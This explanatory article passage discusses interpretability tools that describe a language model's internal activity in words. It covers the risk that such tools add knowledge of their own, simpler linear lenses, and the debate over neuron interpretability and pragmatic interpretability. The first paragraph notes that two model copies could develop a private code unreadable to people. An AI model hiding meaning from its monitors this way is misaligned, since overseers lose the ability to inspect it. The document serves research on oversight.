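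The descriptions became more informative during training for all three models the researchers tested. They could, for example, include a user's occupation when the user had only hinted at it. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "banana" stood for a bus company and still recover the numbers just as well.

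The tool may also add knowledge rather than reveal it, because the copy that writes the description has all the model's knowledge. If the numbers represent only the question about the Volvo B58, this copy might work out the answer itself and include it in the description. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the model had been thinking of Volvo Buses. Researchers could test for this by replacing the numbers with ones from a random network. If the tool still produced fluent descriptions of thoughts, they would have to come from the tool.

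Simpler tools are less likely to work out the answer themselves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads concepts from a model's middle layers using one linear map per layer, which can hardly answer a question by itself. In preliminary results, the lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. However, it produces separate concepts and doesn't explain how the model uses them.

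Researchers disagree about how far this kind of work can go. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and that earlier networks looked tangled largely because of fixable flaws in their design and in the tools for studying them. In an older image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *I Can See Everything* that the advance is important but that some people have exaggerated it, partly because the most striking before-and-after figures for language models don't compare like with like.

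Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, researchers would still need to know how the neurons work together. A network could have one neuron for Volvo and another for buses without connecting either to "B58". Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems.

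Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their own tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and checked its findings with independent methods. If such a tool described part of the silent agent's memory as "red goes with the left button", an engineer would have a good reason to change that part and see whether the agent's choice of button also changed. Before that test, the description would be weak evidence that the agent could do anything.
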